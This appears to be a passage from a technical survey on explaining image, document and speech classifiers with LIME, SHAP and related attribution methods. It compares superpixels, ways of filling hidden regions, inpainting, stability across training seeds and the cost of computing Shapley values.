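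Scanned documents are harder because a page consists of text blocks, tables and white space instead of objects with their own colours. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared superpixels with boxes drawn around the text by character-recognition software, a plain grid, and combinations of the two.

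| Features | Agreement between runs | Fit of the weighted sum | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, plus one region for the rest of the page | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
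| Text boxes, plus a 30 by 10 grid for the rest | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The first column of numbers shows how similarly LIME ranks the regions when it repeats the explanation with new random copies. The second is R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the weighted sum reproduces. Insertion starts with the regions hidden and reveals them from most to least important, so the output should rise quickly if the explanation is good. Deletion hides them in the same order, so the output should fall quickly.

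Text boxes did best overall, but the plain grid gave the most repeatable rankings even though its cells don't follow the content of the page. Much of the improvement in repeatability therefore seems to come from having fewer features, whether or not they are meaningful. The insertion scores are also hard to compare. The score fell from 0.76 to 0.18 when the rest of the page became one extra feature, presumably because the text-box version never hides the lines and margins, so the network has more information from the start.

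The more convincing result concerns an identification code that appears on many pages in this collection and gives away their category. Earlier researchers had found that networks rely on this shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand, and LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39, so anyone looking at only the top few superpixels would miss it. They blame superpixels that merge the code with the background around it. The comparison includes only pages where the text boxes ranked the code first, so it cannot show whether SLIC ever found a code that the boxes missed.

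Superpixels work better than a square grid on photographs. Pihlgren and Främling tested more than 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 photographs and three networks. They scored each explanation by covering pixels in order of attribution, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and taking the difference between the average outputs. Replacing a 7 by 7 grid with about 49 SLIC superpixels raised LIME's score from 15.0 to 17.4 percent and SHAP's from 14.6 to 17.5. The choice between LIME and SHAP made less difference, changing the score by at most 0.4 points.

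*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) uses SAM to get segments closer to what a person would pick out. It discards segments smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, with a car's door below the car. It can explain the image using large parts first, then split the most important ones and run again. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user draw the outlines, because automatic segmentation goes wrong on half-hidden objects, zebra stripes and many medical images. Both approaches make explanations easier to read, but a network may not use the parts that people see. Knab and colleagues acknowledge this and add numerical tests to their user study.

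A model's reason for a classification may not correspond to any particular part of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Showing and hiding superpixels cannot explain this label, because the tint covers the whole image. LIMEcraft partly deals with this problem by letting the user change the colour, shape or position of an outlined area. Hryniewska and colleagues tried this on a photograph of a mole, which a network had classified correctly with 55 percent confidence. After they changed the mole's colour, the network classified it as a benign keratosis, a different kind of growth, with 99.8 percent confidence. The edit showed that the mole's colour affected the classification, whereas an ordinary heatmap could have shown only that the mole mattered.

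### What to put in place of a hidden part

Most image classifiers need a value for every pixel, so a hidden region has to be filled with something. By default, LIME fills each hidden superpixel with its own average colour. Sokol and Flach show how this can go wrong, using a photograph of a husky that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with 83 percent probability. When they filled every superpixel except one with its average colour, the probability was still 77 percent. When they used black instead, it was 9 percent.

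The average-colour version looks like a mosaic of the original. Its patches follow the dog's outline and keep roughly the right colours, so the network can still recognise the dog. Hiding most of the picture this way lowers the network's output by only six points, so an explanation based on such copies would understate the importance of almost everything in the picture.

Sokol and Flach then tested 100 photographs with eight ways of colouring the hidden parts. Filling each hidden segment with its average colour consistently changed the output less than the other methods, and the gap grew as the number of segments rose from 5 to 40, because smaller segments are more uniform and look more like their averages. Black, white, red, green, blue, pink and random colours all had similar effects. Sokol and Flach recommend avoiding average colours.

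A single colour hides more, but the fall to 9 percent could mean either that the network lost the evidence for a dog or that it reacted to a large black shape unlike anything in its training data. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call the second effect missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out square patches of photographs and tested ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the results. As they removed more patches, its answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, its answers had little to do with what was still visible.

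They also made LIME explanations with eight different filling colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed only slightly more than random ones would. This is compatible with Sokol and Flach's finding that different single colours behave alike, because they measured the average size of the change in output. Black and red can reduce the output equally on average and still lead LIME to rank different regions highest.

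Even a tiny difference in the colour used to cover part of an image can matter. The background in one set of *AttributionLab* images is a very dark grey, 20 out of 255 in each colour channel. Zhang and colleagues tested occlusion, a simpler method that covers one area at a time. It passed when the cover was exactly that grey but failed when the cover was black, though most people could hardly tell the two colours apart. Their network is an extreme case because they designed it to respond unpredictably to any colour outside a fixed set.

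The same problem affects insertion and deletion, the tests that researchers use to choose between explanations, because they also cover parts of the image. When Zhang and colleagues ranked explanation methods by insertion score, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.42 for a network that ignored unfamiliar colours and 0.02 for the one that reacted to them. This is a reason for caution about the scores in the document study and in Pihlgren and Främling's comparison, although their comparison averages out some of the effect by covering pixels in both orders.

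One solution is to use a network that still works when part of the image is missing. Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, and Jain and colleagues left out the patches they wanted to hide. The transformer usually gave the same answer or a related one, and its explanations no longer depended on the colour used to fill hidden areas. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports more examples of partly hidden images that transformers classified correctly and ResNet-50 did not. This method works only if the model is a transformer and the user can change how it reads its input. For ResNet-50, Jain and colleagues got a similar improvement by retraining it on images with half the patches missing, but retraining produces a new network, which may reach its answers differently from the one that needed explaining.

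Black patches can still cause errors in a transformer that processes them like any other patches. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a transformer correctly classified as having a tumour. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the transformer classified it as healthy, although the tumour was still visible. LIME would count those parts as evidence for a tumour.

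Their remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its outputs. It replaces *z*, which now stands for the list of raw scores for the possible classes, with *Wz* + *b*. It chooses the numbers in *W* and *b* so that the corrected answer for a partly hidden image matches the network's answer for the complete one. With two classes, there are only six numbers to learn. In tests on medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did. It also improved explanations of brain scans on a standard measure. One possible objection is that the hidden patches are chosen at random and sometimes cover the tumour itself. MCal then learns to restore the original answer even though hiding the tumour should change it, so it may remove some of the tumour's real effect along with the bias.

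### Filling the gap with generated content

Another approach is to replace the hidden part with something that could plausibly have been there. An inpainter is a neural network that does this from the surrounding pixels. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) were among the first to combine one with LIME, in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. They wanted an alternative to greying out parts of the image. When they greyed out parts of the background in a photograph of a freight car, the classifier's probability for "freight car" fell from 0.83 to 0.003, although the car was still visible.

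They also removed the bird from 1,000 bird photographs in four ways and checked how often a classifier still named the right species:

| What replaced the bird | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| A blurred version of the bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Turning the bird grey leaves its outline visible, while replacing it with generated background removes the outline too. Replacing it with noise removed even more, but no real photograph contains a bird-shaped patch of noise, so the classifier may have been reacting to the noise.

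The inpainter failed at the opposite task. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and used the inpainter to replace the background, it filled in feathers and beaks. This matters for LIME because it hides superpixels at random, which often removes most of the background while leaving parts of the object.

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tested a newer inpainter, LaMa, in *Inpainting Insights*. In one test image, which shows a sticking plaster, LIME ranked the plaster as the most important part when it used LaMa, but not when it used any of eight simple fillings, including black and several kinds of average colour. They also measured how far the altered images differed from real photographs, using a standard distance on which lower is better. LaMa's images scored 6.7, average colours 30.5 and the older inpainter 56.5, so by this measure the older inpainter was less realistic than the flat patches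 it was meant to improve on.

To test the explanations, Lindl and colleagues cropped 100 photographs to the regions that each method ranked highest, and checked whether the classifier still recognised the object. The score rewards a small crop and a confident answer. LaMa's best setting beat ordinary LIME by 0.19 on a logarithmic scale, roughly equivalent to getting the same confidence from a crop 17 percent smaller. That is a modest gain, and it has several costs:

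- **The inpainter can put the object back.** In a picture of rose hips, a few leftover pixels at the edge were enough for LaMa to redraw the hips that LIME had hidden. Hiding an extra border of eight pixels solved this, but a wider border also hides part of the neighbouring superpixels.
- **The explanations are less repeatable.** Agreement between runs fell from 0.89 to 0.85. Lindl and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the filling for one superpixel depends on which others are hidden at the same time.
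- **It is slower.** An explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4.4.

Inpainting also changes what the attribution means, because it now compares the object with whatever the inpainter generates in its place. The explanation therefore depends on a second neural network. This is easiest to defend when there is an obvious replacement. It is less clear what should fill the space behind a sofa, for example, than what should replace a lesion. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) mentions medical studies that replaced lesions with realistic healthy tissue, which is the comparison a doctor would want.

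### One image at a time

Even with perfect cuts and fillings, these attributions would describe only one image because, as Sokol and Flach point out, each list of ones and zeros is valid only for the image it was made for. Superpixel 12 may be a dog's ear in one photograph and a strip of sky in another, and some photographs may have only ten superpixels. Stacking the lists would produce rows of different lengths with no shared columns, so SUBPLEX would have no explanation matrix to load.

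Ribeiro and colleagues faced this problem in the original LIME paper when they wanted to choose a few examples that would give a user a good overview of a model. For text, they built an explanation matrix with one column per word, measured each word's importance as the square root of its column's total attribution, and picked documents that together covered the most important words. For images, they wrote that the measure would need something comparable between superpixels, such as their colours, and left this for future work.

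Grouping patches by colour would at least produce columns, but a column for "brown patches" would combine dogs with tree trunks and furniture. Cutting every image into the same 4 by 4 grid would produce 16 columns, which might work for forms with a standard layout. But in ordinary photographs, a dog on the left of one image and a dog on the right of another would fall into different columns, as they would with pixels.

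## What can serve as a feature of a recording?

Speech reaches a model in one of three forms. The waveform is the raw list of samples, usually 16,000 per second. A spectrogram is a picture computed from the waveform, with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical. Each cell shows how much energy the sound has at one frequency at one moment, so a vowel appears as a few bright bands, called formants, and an "s" as a diffuse patch near the top. The third form is an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a network. For example, the first layers of wav2vec2, a widely used speech network, turn the waveform into one such list for every 20 milliseconds.

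Two seconds of speech make 32,000 samples, 100 embedding lists, or 8,000 spectrogram cells (with 80 frequency bands and a time step of 20 milliseconds). These numbers mean little individually, so researchers have tried larger features:

| Feature | Typical length | Does it mean the same thing in every recording? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time slice | 10 to 70 milliseconds | No, unless the recordings are aligned |
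| Patch of the spectrogram | Varies | No |
| Phoneme (a single speech sound) | About 80 milliseconds | Yes |
| Word | A few tenths of a second | Yes, apart from differences in context |
| Pitch, speaking rate or noise level | The whole recording | Yes |

The last three could provide shared columns, but someone first has to find where each phoneme or word begins and ends.

### Slices and patches

Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, cut recordings into slices of 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds. They adapted methods from image rather than text classification because a slice, like a pixel, has no meaning on its own.

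A transcript is harder to explain than a label such as "dog", because silencing part of a recording may change only one word in ten. Wu and colleagues used two rules to decide whether the transcript had changed. The strict rule counted any different word as a change, while the lenient rule allowed different words if the new transcript stayed close in meaning to the original. They then looked for a small set of slices of the recording that was enough to reproduce the transcript.

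One comparison covered explanations for three speech recognisers on the same 100 recordings. Under the strict rule, one method's explanations agreed on 98 percent of the slices, but they kept 92 percent of each recording on average, which left little room for disagreement. The best compromise used the lenient rule and reached 74 percent agreement, but its explanations still kept 56 percent of the recording, which is too much to be of much help.

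*SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) divides the spectrogram by frequency as well as time. It runs SLIC, a superpixel algorithm, on the spectrogram as if it were a photograph, so the patches tend to follow the formants. It uses 400 to 600 patches per second of speech and 20,000 partly hidden copies per explanation, compared with about 1,000 for LIME on a photograph.

Hiding patches is less of a problem in spectrograms than in photographs. Fucci and colleagues set hidden cells to the recording's average energy. Many speech models, including theirs, are trained on some spectrograms with blocks removed in this way, so the altered copies somewhat resemble their training data.

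The deletion test removes the parts of a recording that an explanation ranks highest. The score is the transcript's average error rate as more is removed, so higher is better. SPES scored 92.5, a regular grid of patches 90.7, and single cells 71.4. Most of the improvement came from grouping cells, and following the shape of the sounds added a little. The maps also made phonetic sense. For "so", they highlighted frequencies above 4,000 Hz, where an "s" has most of its energy, and for "no" they peaked near 300 Hz, where the murmur of an "n" lies.

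Parts of a transcript depend little on the sound. When Fucci and colleagues hid words that the model had already generated, they found a question mark often depended on an earlier "what", and "years" on a number before it. An explanation that covers only the audio would have to attribute these to some part of the recording, even if the recording held no evidence for them.

### Phonemes with known boundaries

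Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, used phoneme recognition to check explanations against a known answer. They took the same sentence from all 630 speakers in TIMIT, a collection of recordings in which linguists have marked by hand where each phoneme starts and ends. They silenced random pieces of each recording, checked whether a given phoneme still appeared in the output, and fitted LIME's weighted sum. The table shows how often the piece containing the phoneme ranked near the top.

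| What LIME silenced | Ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the linguists' segments | 40% | 62% | 67% |
| The linguists' segments, within a short window | 49% | 76% | 83% |
| Slices of 70 milliseconds, within a short window | 86% | 96% | 97% |

Restricting the silence to a short window helped because distant sounds rarely affect a phoneme. More surprisingly, equal slices beat the linguists' boundaries. Wu and colleagues think the scoring is partly responsible. Nearly 40 percent of the true segments overlapped more than one slice, usually two, and a hit on any of them counted. The 96 percent is good evidence that LIME can find roughly where a phoneme is, but not that time slices are better features than phonemes. The test also assumes that the recogniser used the sound of the phoneme itself, so a correct explanation would fail if the recogniser used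 the end of the previous vowel instead.

Few datasets have boundaries like these because experts have to mark them in each recording. Two large speech collections, LibriSpeech and Common Voice, don't have them. Forced alignment software can estimate boundaries from a recording and its transcript, but it makes mistakes.

This study also had shared columns, which is unusual for speech. Everyone read the same sentence, so the eighth segment was roughly the same sound in every recording, much as a position on a brain template is the same part of every brain. Wu and colleagues could therefore compare groups of speakers. The recogniser often wrote "uw" (as in "food") for "er" (as in "bird") at two places in the sentence. For women, 64 percent of these errors were at the first place, compared with 47 percent for men. The most important segments for women were also near the first place, while two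 of the top three for men were near the second. This comparison would not be possible with recordings of ordinary conversation, where the eighth segment could be any sound.

### Removing words and changing the voice

Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, used words as features. A speech recogniser estimates when each word starts and ends. Their program then silences one word at a time, and the drop in the classifier's probability is the word's attribution. One of their examples is a spoken command, which the classifier has to sort by action, object and location:

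| Output | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

In each row, the word one would expect has the highest score. But "the" influences the action slightly more than "turn" does, perhaps because silencing "the" also cuts off the end of "up".

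Removing one word at a time can miss evidence that occurs twice. If someone says "louder, turn up the volume" and either "louder" or "up" is enough for the classifier, silencing one of them doesn't change the output, so both get a score of zero. Pastor and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. SHAP would split the credit between the two words, because it also considers cases where the other word is already missing.

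Words can be compared between recordings, so Pastor and colleagues averaged each word's attributions over the whole test set, much as SUBPLEX averages a column. "Pause" counted towards the action "deactivate", as it should, but also towards "decrease", which a developer could investigate.

Silencing the high-scoring words, to check whether they mattered, reduced the probability of the predicted action by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.29 for words ranked at random. Keeping only the high-scoring words reduced it by 0.16, compared with 0.47 for random ones. When the task was to recognise emotion, the drop from keeping only the high-scoring words was 0.31, compared with 0.45 for random ones. This smaller advantage would be expected if emotion is partly in the tone of voice.

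Properties of the whole recording, such as pitch, cannot be removed, so Pastor and colleagues changed them in steps. They raised and lowered the pitch, sped up and slowed down the speech, and added noise or echo, then averaged the drop in probability over the steps. For the spoken commands, noise had the largest effect (0.35 to 0.69, depending on the output), followed by echo (0.11 to 0.27). Pitch had almost no effect (at most 0.04).

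These numbers aren't comparable to the attributions for words. A score of 0.69 for noise means that adding noise would change the answer, not that noise already in the recording led to it. Such a change is unsurprising when the added noise drowns out the words. The scores also depend on how much noise the researchers added.

In *Beyond saliency*, Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025) measured such properties without changing them. They took the five stretches of 0.15 seconds that mattered most to an emotion classifier and computed properties such as loudness, pitch and breathiness. The stretches from angry voices had an average loudness of 2.03 on a standard scale, compared with 0.19 for sad ones. People can understand an explanation in these terms. However, the angry stretches were only 0.43 louder than the complete recordings they came from, and their pitch was slightly lower, although in theory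 anger raises it. Most of the difference between angry and sad voices was present in the recordings as a whole, so it reveals little about what the classifier used.

*CoLMbo-SV* (2026), a paper on checking a speaker's identity, argues that explanations of speech have to use quantities such as pitch, formants and voice quality, because people can check them against the signal. A list of words would be little use for a task that depends on the voice.

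### Nine versions of the same model

In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations stay the same when a model is retrained. For each task, they trained wav2vec2 nine times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training.

| Task | What should decide the answer | Accuracy |
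|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | Voice | 99.9% |
| Which of 40 people is speaking | Voice | 99.0% |
| Action in a spoken command | Words | 99.7% |
| Object in the command | Words | 99.9% |
| Location in the command | Words | 99.9% |

The nine versions nearly always gave the same answers. They also started from the same pretrained network, and Shen and colleagues kept its first layers fixed. The researchers therefore assumed that the versions would use similar evidence, so a reliable method should highlight the same parts of a recording for all nine.

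Shen and colleagues applied four methods to the waveform, the spectrogram and the embedding. Two use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input number changed slightly. Saliency takes the gradient at the recording itself, while Integrated Gradients averages it along a path from silence to the recording and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. The other two silence parts of the recording. Feature Ablation silences one piece at a time, and LIME silences random combinations. For the waveform, LIME and Feature Ablation used pieces of 10 milliseconds, because anything finer took too much computing.

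Let *T<sub>i</sub>* be the 20 percent of features with the highest scores for version *i*. The agreement between two versions is the share of these features that they have in common, averaged over all the recordings:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{|T_i|}$$

With 100 time steps, each version has a top 20. If two versions share nine of their top 20 steps, their agreement is 45 percent. Two random rankings would share about four, or 20 percent. Nine versions make 36 pairs to compare.

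At high resolution, Integrated Gradients was usually the best method, but its agreement stayed under 50 percent for most tasks. The main exception was gender, where agreement reached about 70 percent on the embedding, with large differences between pairs. LIME was barely better than random in most cases.

Agreement on the spoken commands never passed 60 percent, even after Shen and colleagues added up the scores within each word, which they had expected to smooth out the differences. Silencing whole words from the start worked much better for the commands, though less well for location than for action and object. Whole words probably work better because neighbouring slices of sound carry almost the same information. Silencing 10 milliseconds of "bedroom" leaves the rest of the word for the model to use, so its output hardly changes and the score is mostly noise. Adding up these noisy scores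 doesn't recover the effect of losing the whole word.

Having fewer features made rankings more repeatable in the study of scanned documents, but it can't be the whole explanation. Shen and colleagues also silenced whole words in the gender and speaker tasks, and found no consistently reliable method there.

### Does the task have to resemble a text task?

Shen and colleagues conclude that standard attribution methods work on speech only when the task is similar to a text task. Their results fit this conclusion, but the gender and speaker tasks used recordings from Common Voice, while the command task used a separate collection. Testing speaker identification on the command recordings would have separated the effect of the task from the effect of the data.

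If the conclusion is right, explanations of text models should be reliable. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested this by training text classifiers with 200 different seeds. They measured how well each version's explanation correlated with the average of the others, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Shen and colleagues'.

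In their simplest task, one class of sentences contained the name "John" and the other "James". The explanations were almost identical from seed to seed, with nearly all the weight on the name. The researchers then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The classifiers were still always right, but the correlation between seeds fell to about 0.7 for that class, because an attribution can't highlight a word that isn't there. Explanations were also more stable for sorting scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics, which have distinctive vocabularies, than for telling news reports from opinion pieces.

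Explanations are therefore not stable for every text task. They seem to be stable when a few identifiable pieces of the input determine the answer, as in many text tasks and in spoken commands.

Speech translation provides a test from the other direction, with a task that depends on the voice. An English speaker who says "I have become a student" doesn't reveal their gender in words, but Italian requires either "diventata" (feminine) or "diventato" (masculine). Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, adapted SPES to explain the choice between two such words. They take the chosen word's share *q* of the two words' combined probability. The score *S* of a patch is how far that share falls when the program hides the patch:

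$$q=\frac{p_{\text{chosen}}}{p_{\text{chosen}}+p_{\text{other}}},\qquad S=q_{\text{before}}-q_{\text{after}}$$

Suppose the probabilities are 0.60 for "diventata" and 0.20 for "diventato". If hiding one patch reduces them to 0.30 and 0.10, the patch scores zero, because it affects the verb but not the gender. If hiding another patch changes them to 0.30 and 0.50, the share of their combined probability that goes to "diventata" falls from 0.75 to 0.375, so the patch scores 0.375.

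*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) used this score to find where the models get the speaker's gender. Hiding the highest-scoring 1 to 20 percent of the spectrogram reversed the gender in 37 to 47 percent of cases. In these cases, "I" was the most important word 36 to 46 percent of the time for the better of the two types of model. The true figure is probably higher, because the alignment software placed word boundaries inaccurately and the next most common words included "was" and "and", which often stood beside "I".

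The voice is present in every word, but this model often relied on a single moment of the recording, so attribution worked reasonably well even though the task has no equivalent in text. Within that moment, the evidence was spread over many frequencies. The formants scored higher than the pitch range, but pitch may still have played a part, because nearly all the successful reversals of the model's prediction also involved hiding some of the pitch range.

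Masculine forms were harder to reverse. For Spanish, hiding the top features changed 61 percent of feminine forms but only 19 percent of masculine ones. Conti and colleagues think the model defaults to the masculine unless the voice sounds feminine. If so, the recording contains no particular evidence for the masculine form that a program could hide, which was also the difficulty with the sentences that lacked "John".

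### Reliable, faithful, or neither

An explanation method is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and faithful if it identifies what the model used. A method that always highlighted the first fifth of a recording would get perfect agreement in Shen and colleagues' test, but it would be useless. Their study tested only reliability and left faithfulness to later work. Conti and colleagues' reversals are evidence of faithfulness, but they come from individual models, so they don't show what would happen with another seed.

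Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, looked at both properties in modern speech recognisers, including OpenAI's Whisper. Their method, LEAF-X, uses attention weights, the numbers inside a transformer that determine how much each moment of the audio contributes to each word it writes. A transformer has many sets of these weights, called heads. LEAF-X gives each head a weight based on

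$$1-\frac{H}{\log T},\qquad H=-\sum_t a_t\log a_t$$

where *a<sub>t</sub>* is the share of attention on moment *t*, and *T* is the number of moments. A head that attends to a single moment gets 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly gets 0.

On Whisper, LEAF-X scored 0.78 for stability, compared with 0.60 for LIME and 0.62 for SHAP. Stability here means that the explanation stays similar after a little noise or a small shift in time. It does not cover retraining, so the score doesn't show whether LEAF-X would have passed Shen and colleagues' test. LEAF-X also did better when Ranjan and colleagues removed the highest-scoring audio and measured the damage. They rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1, so the results rank the methods but don't show how good the best one is.

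Even a faithful explanation may show only where in a recording the model found its evidence. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five models that answer questions about sounds. They assembled ten-second scenes from separate recordings, so they knew when each sound occurred, and computed Shapley values for short windows of time. A model passed the test if a sound's share of the attribution exceeded its share of the scene's length. If a dog barked for two of the ten seconds, for example, those seconds had to get more than 20 percent of the attribution. The models often passed and still gave the wrong answer, especially when they had to count sounds or put them in order. In those cases, a heatmap highlighting the barking would look convincing even though the model had misinterpreted the recording.

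### Whether the seeds produce different models

The explanation method may not be the cause of low agreement between seeds. If one version of a model recognises a speaker by vowels and another by breathing, faithful explanations should differ. Equally accurate versions can still differ in this way. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recogniser on 460 hours of audiobooks with six seeds. The error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on other audiobooks but up to 8.57 points apart on Common Voice, and the version that did best on audiobooks did worst there. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the differences between seeds on most measures of fairness.

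Shen and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of recordings they trained them on, where such differences are hardest to see. Feature Ablation silences the same pieces every time, so when it gives different results for two seeds, the models must differ. LIME chooses its combinations at random, which adds variation that doesn't come from the models. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the recording and silence, which on the embedding is identical for all nine versions, so some of its 70 percent agreement on gender could come from the recordings instead of the models.

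A difference between models can be trivial. When two neighbouring slices carry almost the same information, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order of importance without any meaningful change in the model. One test would be to hide the parts that most affect one version's answer, then run both versions on what is left. If only the first version's answer changes, the two use different evidence. If both change, the explanation method has exaggerated the difference between them.

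## What happens when there are thousands of features?

A tool like SUBPLEX has to compute attributions, cluster them and show the result. All three steps get harder as the number of features grows. Yuan and colleagues worked through a small case and a large one with the 2022 version:

| | Loan applications | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 1,975 | 12,284 |
| Features | 22 | About 17,000 words, cut to 137 |
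| Computing SHAP values | 0.37 seconds | Over an hour |
| Clustering and projection | 5 to 8 seconds | About 17 seconds, after the cut |

SHAP took about 0.2 milliseconds per applicant and at least 290 milliseconds per tweet, probably because the neural language model that sorts tweets into positive, negative and neutral is slow to run. The 17,000 columns are not the main reason. SHAP only has to divide the output among the words in each tweet, a few dozen at most, and the other columns appear afterwards, when the program puts all the tweets into one table. A photograph is harder because every pixel is a feature of the same input.

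### Too many combinations

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every combination of known and hidden features. Each extra feature doubles the number:

| Input | Features | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Loan application | 22 | 4,194,304 |
| Photograph divided into superpixels | 50 | About 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Photograph of 224 by 224 pixels | 50,176 | A number with more than 15,000 digits |

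At a thousand model runs per second, explaining the loan application would take 70 minutes and explaining the superpixels would take about 36,000 years. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, puts the practical limit at about 20 features.

Sampling averages over a limited number of random feature orders instead of all of them. Each order takes about one model run per feature, and halving the error takes four times as many orders.

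Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, proved a guarantee of this kind. To keep the error below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, their algorithm needs a number of runs at most proportional to

$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

where *n* is the number of features. This is far better than 2<sup>*n*</sup>, but ε measures the error of the whole list of attributions. Suppose the attributions add up to 1 and are equal for all *n* pixels. Each is then 1/*n*, and the length of the list, treated as a vector, is only 1/√*n*. Keeping the error at a tenth of that length means setting ε to 0.1/√*n*, and the formula then grows with *n*². Going from 50 superpixels to 50,176 pixels could therefore take a million times as many runs, not a thousand. Real images usually concentrate the evidence in fewer pixels, so the practical cost may be lower.

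A popular trick is to test sets of features in pairs. Whenever the program reveals some features and hides the rest, it also tries the reverse. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works by proving that Shapley values depend only on the difference between the two outputs in each pair. In the earlier loan example, the output was 0.80 with both income and debt, 0.30 with neither, 0.50 with income only and 0.40 with debt only. The difference is 0.50 for the first pair and 0.10 for the second. Income's attribution is (0.50 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.30, and debt's is (0.50 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.20.

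Their method, OddSHAP, uses decision trees to find the combinations that matter and then estimates those more carefully. They compared it with other estimators at about 100 model runs per feature. On a crime dataset with 101 features, its average squared error was 0.13, compared with 2.7 for random orders. That was the largest input in the comparison, as the image model had only 16 patches and the text model 14 words. At 100 runs per feature, a photograph with 50,176 pixels would take about five million runs, or 84 minutes at a thousand runs per second. An explanation matrix for a thousand photographs would take 58 days.

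*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and Thies, 2026) chooses each new combination by how much it is expected to improve the estimate. Choosing takes computing time, so the method is worthwhile when the model is slow. It beats the best non-adaptive methods when a model run takes a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs are enough. Three thousand runs at that speed take five minutes, which is fine for one input, but a thousand inputs would take three and a half days.

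### Grouping features and using the model's structure

Superpixels reduce 50,176 features to 50, but they can change how the credit is divided. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog only when three particular pixels are all visible. Each pixel gets a third of the credit. If two of them belong to the same superpixel, the program divides the credit between two features instead of three, and each gets half. The third pixel's share rises from a third to a half, although the classifier is the same.

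XRAI, a method that Sarpong and Commey describe, groups pixels into regions after computing an attribution for each pixel. It adds up the attributions in each region and divides by the region's area. This makes the result easier to read but doesn't save any model runs.

Some shortcuts use the structure of the model. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees, in a number of steps proportional to *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves per tree and *D* their depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, *TLD*² is about 230,000, however many columns the table has. This is why SHAP can be so fast on tables, but the shortcut doesn't help with an image network, which isn't built from trees.

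For neural networks, Integrated Gradients needs only 20 to 300 steps between a blank input and the real one, and a single calculation at each step gives the gradient for every pixel. At 50 steps each, a thousand photographs take 50,000 of these calculations instead of five billion model runs. The user needs access to the inside of the network and has to choose the blank input. If the blank input is black, black pixels always get an attribution of zero, which is a problem when the network is recognising a black dog.

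These methods do not all produce the same explanation. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Using a faster method in SUBPLEX could therefore change the resulting groups as well as shorten the wait.

### Words that work together

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, look at a different problem with long inputs, using the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model gives it these scores for being favourable, with the other words left in place:

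| Words visible | Score |
|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 0.9 |
| "never" only | 0.3 |
| "fails" only | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.6 |

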